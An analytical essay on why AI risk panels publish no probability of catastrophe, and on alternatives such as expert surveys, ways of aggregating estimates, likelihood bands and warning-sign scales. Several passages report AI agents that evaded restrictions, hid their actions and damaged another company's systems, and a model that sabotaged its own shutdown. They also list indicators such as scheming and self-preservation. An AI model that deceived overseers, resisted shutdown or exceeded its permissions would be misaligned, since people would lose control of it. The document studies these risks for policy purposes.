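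The preliminary report listed the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance among the possible subjects of later briefs. The panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

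## Why no panel has published a probability of AI catastrophe

Governments have a motive to keep alarming numbers out of official reports, so their control over the text may explain why no panel has published a probability of AI catastrophe. The table shows what control governments have over each body's text and which probabilities that body publishes.

| Body | Who nominates the experts | Who approves the text | Probabilities |
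|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments and observer organisations | Governments, line by line for the summary | Likelihood words with defined ranges, but none for emissions scenarios |
| IPBES | Governments and other organisations | Governments, line by line for the summary | Optional, with a few likelihood words |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair picks the writers; governments and international organisations nominate advisers | The chair | Some for the pace of AI progress, none for catastrophe |
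| UN panel on AI | Candidates apply, and governments may put names forward | The panel's members | None for catastrophe, though the panel reports survey medians for productivity |

The IPCC prints many probabilities and the AI bodies print few, which is the reverse of what would happen if governments were keeping probabilities out. In 2001 governments even approved a likelihood for a possible disaster, a substantial rise in sea level from the West Antarctic ice sheet.

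Four bodies are too few to settle the question. Most of the IPCC's probabilities concern physical quantities such as temperature, and it has never published one for the collapse of civilisation. Writers who want governments to use their work may also leave out an unwelcome number without being told to. But that would be the writers' decision, and approval sessions cannot explain why reports that don't go through them lack a probability.

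### Stated and inferred reasons

Bengio has led both AI assessments, so he is best placed to explain why they give no probability of catastrophe. But his clearest explanation concerns his own estimate rather than the reports. Most of the other explanations are inferences from what the panels say about related matters.

| Explanation | Stated or inferred | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| There are no past cases and no accepted model | Stated | The UN panel's September brief found no reliable estimate; Bengio says there are no data to calculate one from |
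| Experts disagree too widely | Inferred | Both AI bodies report the disagreement |
| The outcome depends on what people choose to do | Inferred | The IPCC's scenario developers gave this reason for emissions |
| A number would amount to policy advice | Inferred | The UN panel's co-chairs give this kind of reason for making no recommendations |
| A number would offend rival states | Inferred | The United States has opposed the UN panel and declined to back the 2026 safety report |
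| Panels summarise research and do not produce estimates | Inferred | The two bodies' terms of reference |

### Nothing to calculate from

In April 2026 the host of a podcast by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, reminded Bengio that he had given a p(doom) of 20% in 2023 and asked whether it had gone up or down. Bengio said he would rather "stay out of the p(doom) game", because giving a number would be "a big commitment" when there were no scientific data for calculating it. He said the probability could be small or large, and he would keep working on the problem unless it was something like 10⁻²⁰.

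The research literature gives him some support. In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues list detailed threat models and estimates of uncertainty among what researchers still lack. They also say there is too little evidence to determine whether the capabilities and tendencies of today's AI would lead to a loss of control. There are also no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency.

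In a probabilistic risk assessment, engineers can estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened by breaking it into steps, estimating the probability of each step and combining the results. Bengio and colleagues list this among the methods that researchers have adapted for advanced AI. The method is harder to apply to AI because nuclear engineers have records of how often pumps and valves fail, while no such records exist for most of the steps towards an AI catastrophe.

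The International AI Safety Report printed a pilot study's probabilities for six years' worth of AI progress happening in two years, even though that event, like an AI catastrophe, has no precedent.

Bengio's position also depends on a rough estimate. He argues that governments should take precautions whether the probability of catastrophe is 0.1%, 1% or 90%, because the harm would be so great. He concedes that this argument would not hold if the probability were small enough, such as 10⁻²⁰. Someone who is confident that the probability is well above one in a billion has made a judgement about its size without the data needed to calculate it.

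### Bengio's own number

The 20% came from a 2023 interview with an Australian radio programme. Bengio gave AI a 50% chance of reaching human-level abilities within a decade. If it did, he thought it more than 50% likely that AI or people would turn the technology against humanity on a large scale, and he gave humanity's defences perhaps a 50% chance of holding.

He set out a similar calculation on his website. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, asks readers to estimate the probabilities of four statements, all of which assume that society makes no relevant change to its rules:

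- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: if A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if A is true and B or C follows, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The probability of catastrophe is then approximately

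P = P_A × [1 − (1 − P_B)(1 − P_C)] × (1 − P_D).

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming the two are independent. If P_A and P_D are both 50%, as in the radio interview, that part has to equal 0.8 for the result to be 20%. It does if B and C each have a probability of about 55%, which fits Bengio's "more than 50%".

The result depends heavily on each estimate. If the defences had a 90% chance of holding, the result would be 4%. If the bracketed part were 0.5 instead of 0.8, it would be 12.5%. Nobody had measured any of these quantities, so the calculation is more a summary of how Bengio's opinions fit together than a measure of how likely a catastrophe was.

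Bengio invited experts in AI and policy to supply values for the formula, but published none of his own with it. He suggested that collecting answers from different groups could be useful. He made this proposal as an individual, and neither of the panels he leads has published results from such an exercise.

The 20% figure is no longer a good guide to his views. According to Fortune (2026), he had felt "desperate" three years earlier but was now very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals. He told 80,000 Hours that the next biggest risk was a dictatorship using AI to hold on to power. An estimate for loss of control would not include that risk.

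He also keeps his opinions separate from his work as chair. When he talked to Transformer about the 2026 edition, he answered some questions expressly as a researcher. One was whether scientists would solve the alignment problem in time, and he said, "I really don't know." This separation is sensible because more than 100 experts contributed to that edition, and many of them would not have accepted his 20%.

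Bengio has no general objection to putting probabilities on things that nobody can observe. Scientist AI, the system he is trying to build, would give the probability that a statement is true and a measure of confidence in that answer. If that confidence were too low, the system could decline to answer. Bengio treats p(doom) much like a question the system would decline, though the panels could instead report the uncertainty, as his design also allows, by saying how wide the range of estimates is.

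### How far experts disagree

Individuals' estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe range from near zero to almost 100%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20% and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at 10–25%. The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These people do not all mean the same thing by "doom", so part of the disagreement may be about definitions.

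Even one person's estimates can differ widely. Hinton has recently put the chance at 10–20%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from the advocacy site If Anyone Builds It, quotes him as saying in 2024 that he thought it was more than 50%. He told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) the same question between 19 May and 10 June. The institute defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which today would be more than 800 million people. The experts gave separate estimates for a future with slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and one with rapid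 progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes the estimated risk as roughly five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the estimate for 2030 is more than twelve times as high. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert also gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100, so the experts thought AI would account for most of the danger.

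These figures are much lower than most of the celebrities', even though killing a tenth of humanity is a far lower threshold than killing everyone. But they leave out some outcomes that many people would call doom, such as a permanent loss of control over AI in which few people die. The medians also don't show how far apart the individual experts were.

The institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, but the median member of the public gave it only 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happened, there was a 50% chance it would happen by 2035. The experts' two medians together imply a chance of about 31% by that year. So forecasters can agree fairly well about an AI disaster when it is small and clearly defined.

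An older survey shows how much the wording can matter. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked one group for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean about 16%. They asked another group the same question but specified that the cause would be people's inability to control advanced AI. The median answer in that group was 10% and the mean about 19%.

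The event in the second question is one way the event in the first could happen, so it cannot be more probable. The higher answers to the second question must have come from the wording or from differences between the groups. The means are far above the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high estimates. A panel that wanted to report what "AI researchers think" would have had to choose among 5%, 10%, 16% and 19%, all from the same survey.

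The IPCC's rules are the best argument that such disagreement justifies publishing no probability. Under those rules, when evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report only those two ratings, with no confidence level or probability. Loss of control fits that description well. IPCC authors assessing it might therefore have withheld a probability too, but they would have had to publish the ratings.

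But a panel can report disagreement in numbers, as the UN panel did when it published very different estimates for productivity. Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly", which could describe a range of 1% to 10% or one of nearly zero to nearly certain. Knowing the range would tell readers whether the experts disagree about the size of the danger or about whether it is real.

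### Choices that people have not made yet

The probability of a catastrophe depends partly on how people respond to earlier warnings. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to impose protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

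According to Bengio and colleagues, whether an AI system could escape control depends partly on whether a company connects it to a power grid or a bank, gives it internet access, and authorises it to run code or move money. A forecaster would have to predict thousands of such decisions by companies under pressure to move quickly.

Government policy can also change within weeks. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It had lifted the suspension by 1 July, according to a reporter quoted in the UN transcript of the launch of the UN panel's preliminary report. A probability of catastrophe that assumed either policy would have been out of date in less than three weeks.

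This is a good reason to avoid a single unconditional figure, but it does not rule out conditional ones. The IPCC gives a range of warming for each emissions scenario, and the experts in the 2026 survey gave different answers for slow and rapid progress. The International AI Safety Report contains four scenarios for AI in 2030, and it could have sought estimates of the danger in each one without deciding which was most likely.

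### When a number reads as a verdict

At the July launch, Bengio said that making policy recommendations would "pollute" the UN panel's ability to supply evidence. The same worry may explain why the panel publishes no probabilities, though this is an inference from how people would use them.

Bengio and colleagues define risk tolerance as the level of risk that an organisation is willing to accept. If a government had decided to tolerate a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, the experts' median for slow progress, 0.08%, would be just below that limit, while their median for rapid progress, 1%, would be ten times the limit. A panel that endorsed the 1% figure would in effect be telling that government to act, even though it had made no recommendation.

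Bengio's public statements make the problem worse. He told 80,000 Hours that even a 1% chance of something going really badly wrong was unacceptable to him, and that as AI approached superintelligence, people should be about 99.999% sure it was not deceiving them. If a panel he chaired published a figure of 5%, readers would already know that he considered a risk that high unacceptable.

Yet the government in this example decided how much risk to accept, and the panel only estimated the risk. Climate scientists similarly project temperatures that readers can compare with the limits in the Paris Agreement. Leaving out a number has also not made the UN panel's text neutral, because the panel has used words that push readers towards action, such as "catastrophic outcomes".

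### Rival governments

The political explanation is that the panels need China, the United States and other countries to keep reading their reports. Maria Ressa said at the July launch that the report was "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it prescribed no policy. A probability of catastrophe would be harder to present as neutral. Most of the leading AI companies are American, and investors would notice if a UN body published the odds of those companies' products causing a disaster. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Anthropic was then weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. The UN panel also has to get through the General Assembly's review in 2027.

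The explanation that panels withhold a number to please governments has the least direct support. Nobody involved has said that a panel dropped a number for this reason. The United States voted against the UN panel's membership before the panel had published anything, so caution about numbers has not won American support. The panel has also risked offence in other ways. It published a whole brief on a break-in by OpenAI's agents, and its preliminary report documents how much of the world's computing power for AI is in the United States.

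Politics may still have had an effect that leaves no record. The 40 members came from 37 countries, so they could easily have expected an argument over any figure and decided to avoid one, especially as they had about six weeks. Minutes of their discussions could show whether they did.

### A duty to summarise

Both AI bodies have to assess existing research. One could argue that if no reliable estimates exist, the panels have nothing to summarise and would exceed their instructions by inventing some. This would explain why the UN panel wrote in its September brief that no reliable estimate was available, and offered none of its own.

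Published estimates do exist, even if they are poor. The UN panel could not have used the June survey in its preliminary report, because the report's figures stop in May, but the AI Impacts survey had been available for more than two years. A panel could have reported that survey's medians along with the problem of wording, since its job is to summarise research.

The International AI Safety Report does more than summarise. Its team worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on some of the forecasts it published, so its mandate evidently allows expert forecasts.

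The lack of an accepted method and the disagreement among experts are therefore the best explanation of why neither panel gives its own probability. They explain much less well why neither publishes estimates collected by others, since a panel can report a survey without agreeing with it.

### What silence costs

Readers who want a number will find one somewhere, as Schneider warned about emissions scenarios in 2001. In September 2026 many found one on social media, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

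Axios reported that some people saw Hubinger's post as a terrible public relations mistake and others as deliberate scaremongering to promote the company before its share sale. Either way, the figure that reached the public came from an employee of a company that builds the technology, and it was unusually high. The median expert in the June survey gave a 5% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050, assuming rapid progress. Hubinger gave more than twice that probability to a much worse event over a much shorter period.

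He may be right and the median expert wrong, since he knows far more than most people about Anthropic's unreleased models. But senators and journalists who wanted to know how unusual his view was could not look it up in either official assessment, where they would have found only that experts disagree. Ressa had described this problem to reporters in July, saying that "quiet loses to loud" and that careful warnings are quiet by nature.

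Without a published probability, risk tolerances also can't be compared with an official estimate. Bengio and colleagues report that companies often set their tolerances implicitly, and that no established mechanism exists for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model. Some companies consider only marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds to that from existing models and other technologies. If each release adds 0.1 percentage points and the company accepts that, ten releases add a full percentage point even though each one passes the test, and only an estimate of the total risk would reveal the increase.

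Bengio argues that governments can act without knowing the probability. In a February 2026 discussion of the latest edition, he said that people must accept the uncertainty and "prepare for all plausible scenarios", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). That is reasonable advice for cheap precautions, which are worth taking at almost any probability, but it is less helpful for expensive ones, which are justified only if the disaster is probable enough.

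### The danger of an official number

The best argument against publishing a probability is that people would trust a weak number too much if it came from an official body. The reaction to Hubinger suggests how this could happen. Axios noted that inside an AI laboratory, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. The public heard it as the kind of safety warning that would ground an aircraft. Even fewer readers would have taken the 10% for a guess if a UN panel had published it.

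An official figure could also reassure people who ought to worry. The median expert's 0.08% by 2030 applies only if AI progress is slow, but a newspaper could print the number without the condition. Similarly, IPBES's estimate of a million threatened species was reported as a million at risk of "imminent" extinction. AI forecasts, including the one for FrontierMath, have also been badly wrong. If a catastrophe figure were equally wrong, a government that relaxed because of it might not get the chance to correct the error.

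Revising the number would also cause problems. If a panel's estimate rose from 2% to 4% because it had reworded a survey question, which AI Impacts' results show can happen, journalists would report that the danger had doubled. The panel would then have to explain that only the wording had changed.

Using words instead of numbers only partly prevents these mistakes, because readers also turn words into numbers, often inaccurately, as Budescu found in experiments. The fear that readers will trust a number too much is a strong argument against a panel announcing a single figure as its own finding, but a weaker argument against reporting how a named group of experts answered a precisely worded question, because readers can see whose guess it is.

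## What a panel could publish instead of a single number

A panel can describe a risk without publishing a single official probability. It could publish a range of other people's estimates, probabilities that apply only under stated conditions, or the results of a formal survey of experts. It could also place a scenario in a broad likelihood band, rate the evidence without giving a likelihood, or track warning signs. Scientific panels and governments have used most of these methods for other dangers, and researchers have begun to try them on AI.

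### Reporting what others have estimated

The easiest option is a table of published estimates with their sources. A panel would need a rule for which estimates to include, and would have to print the event, the date and the conditions beside each number. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did roughly this for productivity. While governments were still negotiating that panel's terms, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommended that the panel's annual report include "all credible positions" on an issue, partly because this would show how uncertain the subject was.

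Published estimates rarely answer the same question. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The paper also cites a forecasting tournament's estimate of about a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century.

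A panel that published "3–21.5%" would be combining two different kinds of event. Saeri and colleagues counted a harm as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. An expert who expected a cyberattack to cost that much but kill no one could give a high figure. The 24 estimates also overlap, since an AI-designed bioweapon could belong under two of the headings, so adding them up would not give a valid total.

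Even when everyone answers the same question, a range shows only the lowest and highest estimates. A reader learns more from the middle half of the estimates, or from a chart of them all.

### Attaching conditions

Saeri and colleagues asked experts to estimate each probability twice, once assuming that organisations and governments continue their existing practices without adding safeguards for AI, and once assuming that they adopt pragmatic safeguards. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if no safeguards were added. With pragmatic safeguards, only five risks stayed above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%.

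A minister can use the difference between the two answers as a rough estimate of what safeguards would achieve. The comparison may also be more reliable than either answer alone, because an expert who overstates every risk by a factor of two will still get the ratio right. But its usefulness depends on how well the safeguards are described, and "pragmatic" can mean many things.

To make a probability conditional on AI's abilities, a panel needs measurable levels of ability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which experts estimate every quantity in a risk model separately for each level. When a new AI system reached the next level, a panel could use the existing estimates for that level instead of starting again.

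A panel could connect such estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which the probability of each step depends on the steps before it. Suppose experts see a 10% chance that an AI agent escapes its operators' control and a 2% chance that an agent that escapes causes mass deaths. The probability of mass deaths by this route is then 0.2%. If an incident leads the experts to raise the 10% to 30%, the result rises to 0.6%, and they don't need to reconsider the 2%.

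*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to list the obstacles. Networks become hard to calculate as they grow, and experts struggle to supply well-calibrated numbers for them. Classical risk assessment also assumes that engineers can name in advance the ways a system might fail, which is doubtful for an AI system that people use for almost anything. The total omits any route to disaster that nobody foresaw, so it will tend to be too low.

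### Surveying experts in an annex

A panel that finds the published estimates too mismatched to use could commission its own survey and print the results in an annex, labeled as the experts' answers rather than the panel's finding. The nearest precedent is the ice-sheet elicitation that the IPCC drew on in 2021.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The experts read the same material, and each writes down an estimate and the reasons for it without consulting the others. They then discuss where they differ most and estimate again, and the organisers combine the second set of estimates. The experts don't have to agree or change their estimates. That would suit the UN panel, whose 40 members otherwise have to find wording that nearly all of them can accept.

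Surveys of this kind are slow and expensive. According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a three-round study typically takes three to four months, and each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. The UN panel had far less time for its preliminary report, so it would have needed a survey that was already under way. *Scalable Delphi* tests AI models as a cheaper substitute for the experts, partly by having the models repeat the ice-sheet exercise. The models might work well for ice sheets, but the public would have good reason to distrust an AI-generated figure for the danger of AI.

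The ice-sheet researchers could weight experts by their answers to test questions, but no such questions exist for AI catastrophes. A panel could instead weight experts by the accuracy of their short-term forecasts about AI, but someone who correctly predicts AI systems' mathematics scores for next year may know little about how governments would respond to an emergency.

### How the method of combining answers decides the headline

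Suppose ten experts give these probabilities for the same catastrophe: 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60%. The organisers can print all ten, but most readers will want one number. The table shows the results of three common methods of combining them, and how each result changes if one expert takes a more extreme view.

| Method | Result | If the lowest estimate were one in a million | If the highest estimate were 99% |
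|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Arithmetic mean | 14.4% | 14.4% | 18.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.7% | 2.4% | 6.9% |

The median is the middle of the ordered list, here halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, so it does not depend on how extreme the other answers are. That protects it against a careless or attention-seeking respondent, but discards information if the expert who said 60% knows something the others don't.

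The arithmetic mean is the sum of the answers divided by ten. It makes sense if one of the experts is right and nobody knows which, because it treats each answer as equally likely to be the right one. In this example the two highest answers make up 70% of the total, and the mean is higher than seven of the ten answers.

To take the geometric mean of odds, the organisers first convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), so that 20% becomes 0.25. They multiply the ten odds together and take the tenth root, which gives 0.049. Converting back gives 0.049/1.049, or 4.7%. An expert who moves from 0.1% to 1% changes the combined odds about as much as one who moves from 50% to 91%, since both multiply their odds by about ten. Differences between small probabilities can therefore change the result substantially, whereas they barely affect the arithmetic mean. Another advantage is that if all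 ten experts learn something that doubles their odds, the combined odds double too. The method's weakness is that a single answer of zero makes the combined result zero, whatever the other nine experts think.

A newspaper could therefore report the same ten answers as a chance of about one in seven (14.4%) or one in twenty (4.7%). On the IPCC's scale, the first is "unlikely" and the second is "extremely unlikely". If a government tolerated no more than 10%, the choice of method would determine whether the risk was acceptable.

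No method of combining estimates is correct for every purpose. A panel can avoid suspicion by choosing its method before it sees the answers, and by publishing the individual estimates so that others can combine them differently. Readers also need to know which method each survey used before comparing them. Saeri and colleagues report means, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians, so their figures would probably differ even if they had asked the same people the same question.

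### Sorting scenarios into likelihood bands

The British government already publishes rough probabilities for disasters in its current *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), released in July. According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the register covers 95 risks, each with a scenario that officials score from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. The likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. For example, officials rate the impact of a future pandemic from an unknown pathogen as catastrophic and its likelihood as 5–25%.

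According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes an earlier edition, the responsible departments first estimate a percentage from data, models and expert analysis and then convert it into a score. Officials who disagree about the exact figure can still agree on a band, as with the IPCC's likelihood words. The bands are narrower at low probabilities, so they distinguish between small risks that the IPCC would describe with the same word.

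The British system uses two time periods, which would make AI risks harder to judge. Officials estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years but that of malicious acts over two, because malicious threats change faster. A cyberattack with a 5% chance over two years has about a 12% chance over five if the danger stays constant, so the same score can stand for different levels of risk. An AI disaster that began with a criminal's instruction and continued after the criminal lost control of the system would be hard to assign to either period.

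Bands do not remove disagreement either. If the ten invented experts' answers covered the same period, they would fall into all five bands, and their median would lie exactly on the border between the third and the fourth. Each scenario is also the worst plausible version of a risk "after excluding highly unlikely extremes", so an official who followed that rule might leave out the outcomes that worry people most about AI.

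The UK government has not used the bands for AI as such. It treats AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge like climate change, and covers it in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*. That document gives no likelihood for AI and says that traditional probabilistic assessment is less effective for chronic risks because they are lasting and systemic. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next edition of the register would include scenarios where people lose control of AI. The minister replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026) that the technology department's separate AI risk register included them.

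The explanation is reasonable for gradual effects such as job losses, but less convincing for a sudden disaster. The government defines an "acute" risk as a discrete event that needs an emergency response, and an AI agent disabling hospitals would surely qualify. Officials have left other gaps, though. Professional Security noted that an earlier edition gave no likelihood or impact scores for attacks on the UK or its partners.

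### Rating the evidence with no likelihood assigned

A panel that thinks any probability would mislead can still say how good the evidence is and state that it has assigned no likelihood, as the IPCC's rules already allow. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (October 2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, organise consensus reports modelled on the IPCC's. It recommends the IPCC's practice of using standard terms, tied to likelihood ranges, to reflect disagreement honestly when experts cannot agree.

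The main objection to such terms is that outsiders misread them, as Budescu found. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites newer evidence of the same problem. A second is that a likelihood scale helps little if the evidence rarely justifies using it. The following example tests how far the IPCC's rules would let an AI panel go in stating likelihoods.

To assess the statement "loss of control of an AI agent causes mass casualties by 2035", a panel first has to define its terms. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes degrees of loss of control, so the panel must choose one. It might count the statement as true only if nobody has a clear way to regain control and at least a million people die before the end of 2035 who would not have died if people had kept control.

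The evidence for the first part of this chain is growing. Agents have evaded restrictions in experiments and, in OpenAI's case, outside them. But there is no case of people being unable to stop an agent, or of an escaped agent killing anyone. Researchers have only theory and scenarios for those steps, so the evidence for the whole statement is limited. Agreement is also low, so the IPCC's grid allows only the two ratings.

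| Form of statement | Do the rules allow it? |
|---|---|
| "There is limited evidence and low agreement that this will happen. No likelihood assigned." | Yes |
| "We cannot rule this out." | Yes; the IPCC wrote this about extreme sea-level rise |
| "This will happen (low confidence)." | No |
| "This is very unlikely." | No |
| "This is about as likely as not." | No, least of all as a way to say "we don't know" |
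| "The probability is 5%." | No |
| "If AI progress is rapid, the probability is 10%." | No, unless the condition brings much better evidence or agreement |
| "In a survey of ten experts, the median answer was 5%." | Yes, as a fact about the survey |

A panel could not use the survey to get around the other prohibitions, because answers ranging from 0.1% to 60% are too far apart to provide the high confidence that the IPCC requires.

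The panel could say more by splitting the statement into separate claims. The claim that AI agents have broken through restrictions set by their operators has at least medium evidence and high agreement, so the rules would allow a confidence rating. Critics of the UN panel dispute whether OpenAI's agents intended anything, but they accept that the break-in happened. A summary could report this claim with high confidence and then state that the evidence on mass casualties is limited. Readers would see which claims are well supported and which are not, though a finance minister weighing the cost of a safeguard would still have no number to use.

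### Watching for warning signs

Governments can also act on observed events without estimating the probability of the final disaster. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven indicators of a coming loss of control: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals, and gradual drift in behaviour. It then defines warning levels.

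| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across different uses, or two indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, concealment, measurable harm |
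| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised and harm on a large scale |

Similar scales exist for terrorism and hunger. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) points to the food insecurity scale used by the UN, where the second of five levels can trigger help. The paper argues that the UN panel needs a method it can repeat each year so that governments can tell whether their policies are reducing the risk.

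Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say what the present level is, and it is hard to determine. In the OpenAI incident, agents hid what they were doing and damaged another company's systems, which meets some of the criteria for level 4. But one incident is not "widespread", and level 2 covers isolated cases. Many of the criteria are joined by "and/or", so two careful readers could place the same event two levels apart.

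Some of the indicators are also broad. The paper counts insecure computer code written by AI as a sign of goals going wrong, citing a study that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of more than 7,700 files. Human programmers write insecure code too, so vulnerabilities alone don't show that an AI's goals have gone wrong. A narrower measure, such as how often a model sabotages its own shutdown, might work better. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 trials. Researchers could repeat that test on every new model and compare the rates if they kept the instructions the same, because clearer instructions reduced the sabotage.

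A warning level cannot fully replace a probability. A government that knows the world is at level 3 still does not know whether the chance of reaching level 5 is 1% or 50%. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues themselves argue that even a 5% probability of the worst case should compel leaders to treat the risk as a security priority. They also admit that by level 4 the systems may already be widely used, and that AI may act too fast for people to respond.

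### Research that could support better estimates

In May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Their report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), describes the assessment of loss-of-control risk as "more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Bengio was on the steering committee, so its agreement with the two AI panels is not fully independent.

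Casper and colleagues want researchers to measure the abilities an AI system would need to escape control, such as copying itself to other computers, resisting shutdown or improving its own software. Each test should record the model, its tools, the task and the budget. They stress that the results are early evidence about components of a loss of control, and don't show that current systems can cause a full one. In a Bayesian network, these measurements would help to replace guesses about the early steps, but they would provide much less evidence about whether an escaped system would kill people.

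Testers can also miss what a model is able to do, because the worst behaviour they find is only a lower bound on the worst possible. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend watching what happens after release as well. In one study they cite, talk of emotional dependence rose sharply on a ChatGPT discussion forum nearly six months before the mainstream press reported on it.

Structured methods for judging events that have not happened yet are common in nuclear safety and aviation but still rare in AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) is one attempt to apply them to AI. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors trace how a system's abilities could lead to harm in society, place each risk in a band and write down their assumptions. A panel could publish such bands without claiming the precision of a single percentage.

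Companies may need these methods before the panels do. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on which methods qualify. They argue that progress will require independent evaluators, more disclosure by companies, and institutions that keep the risk models up to date.
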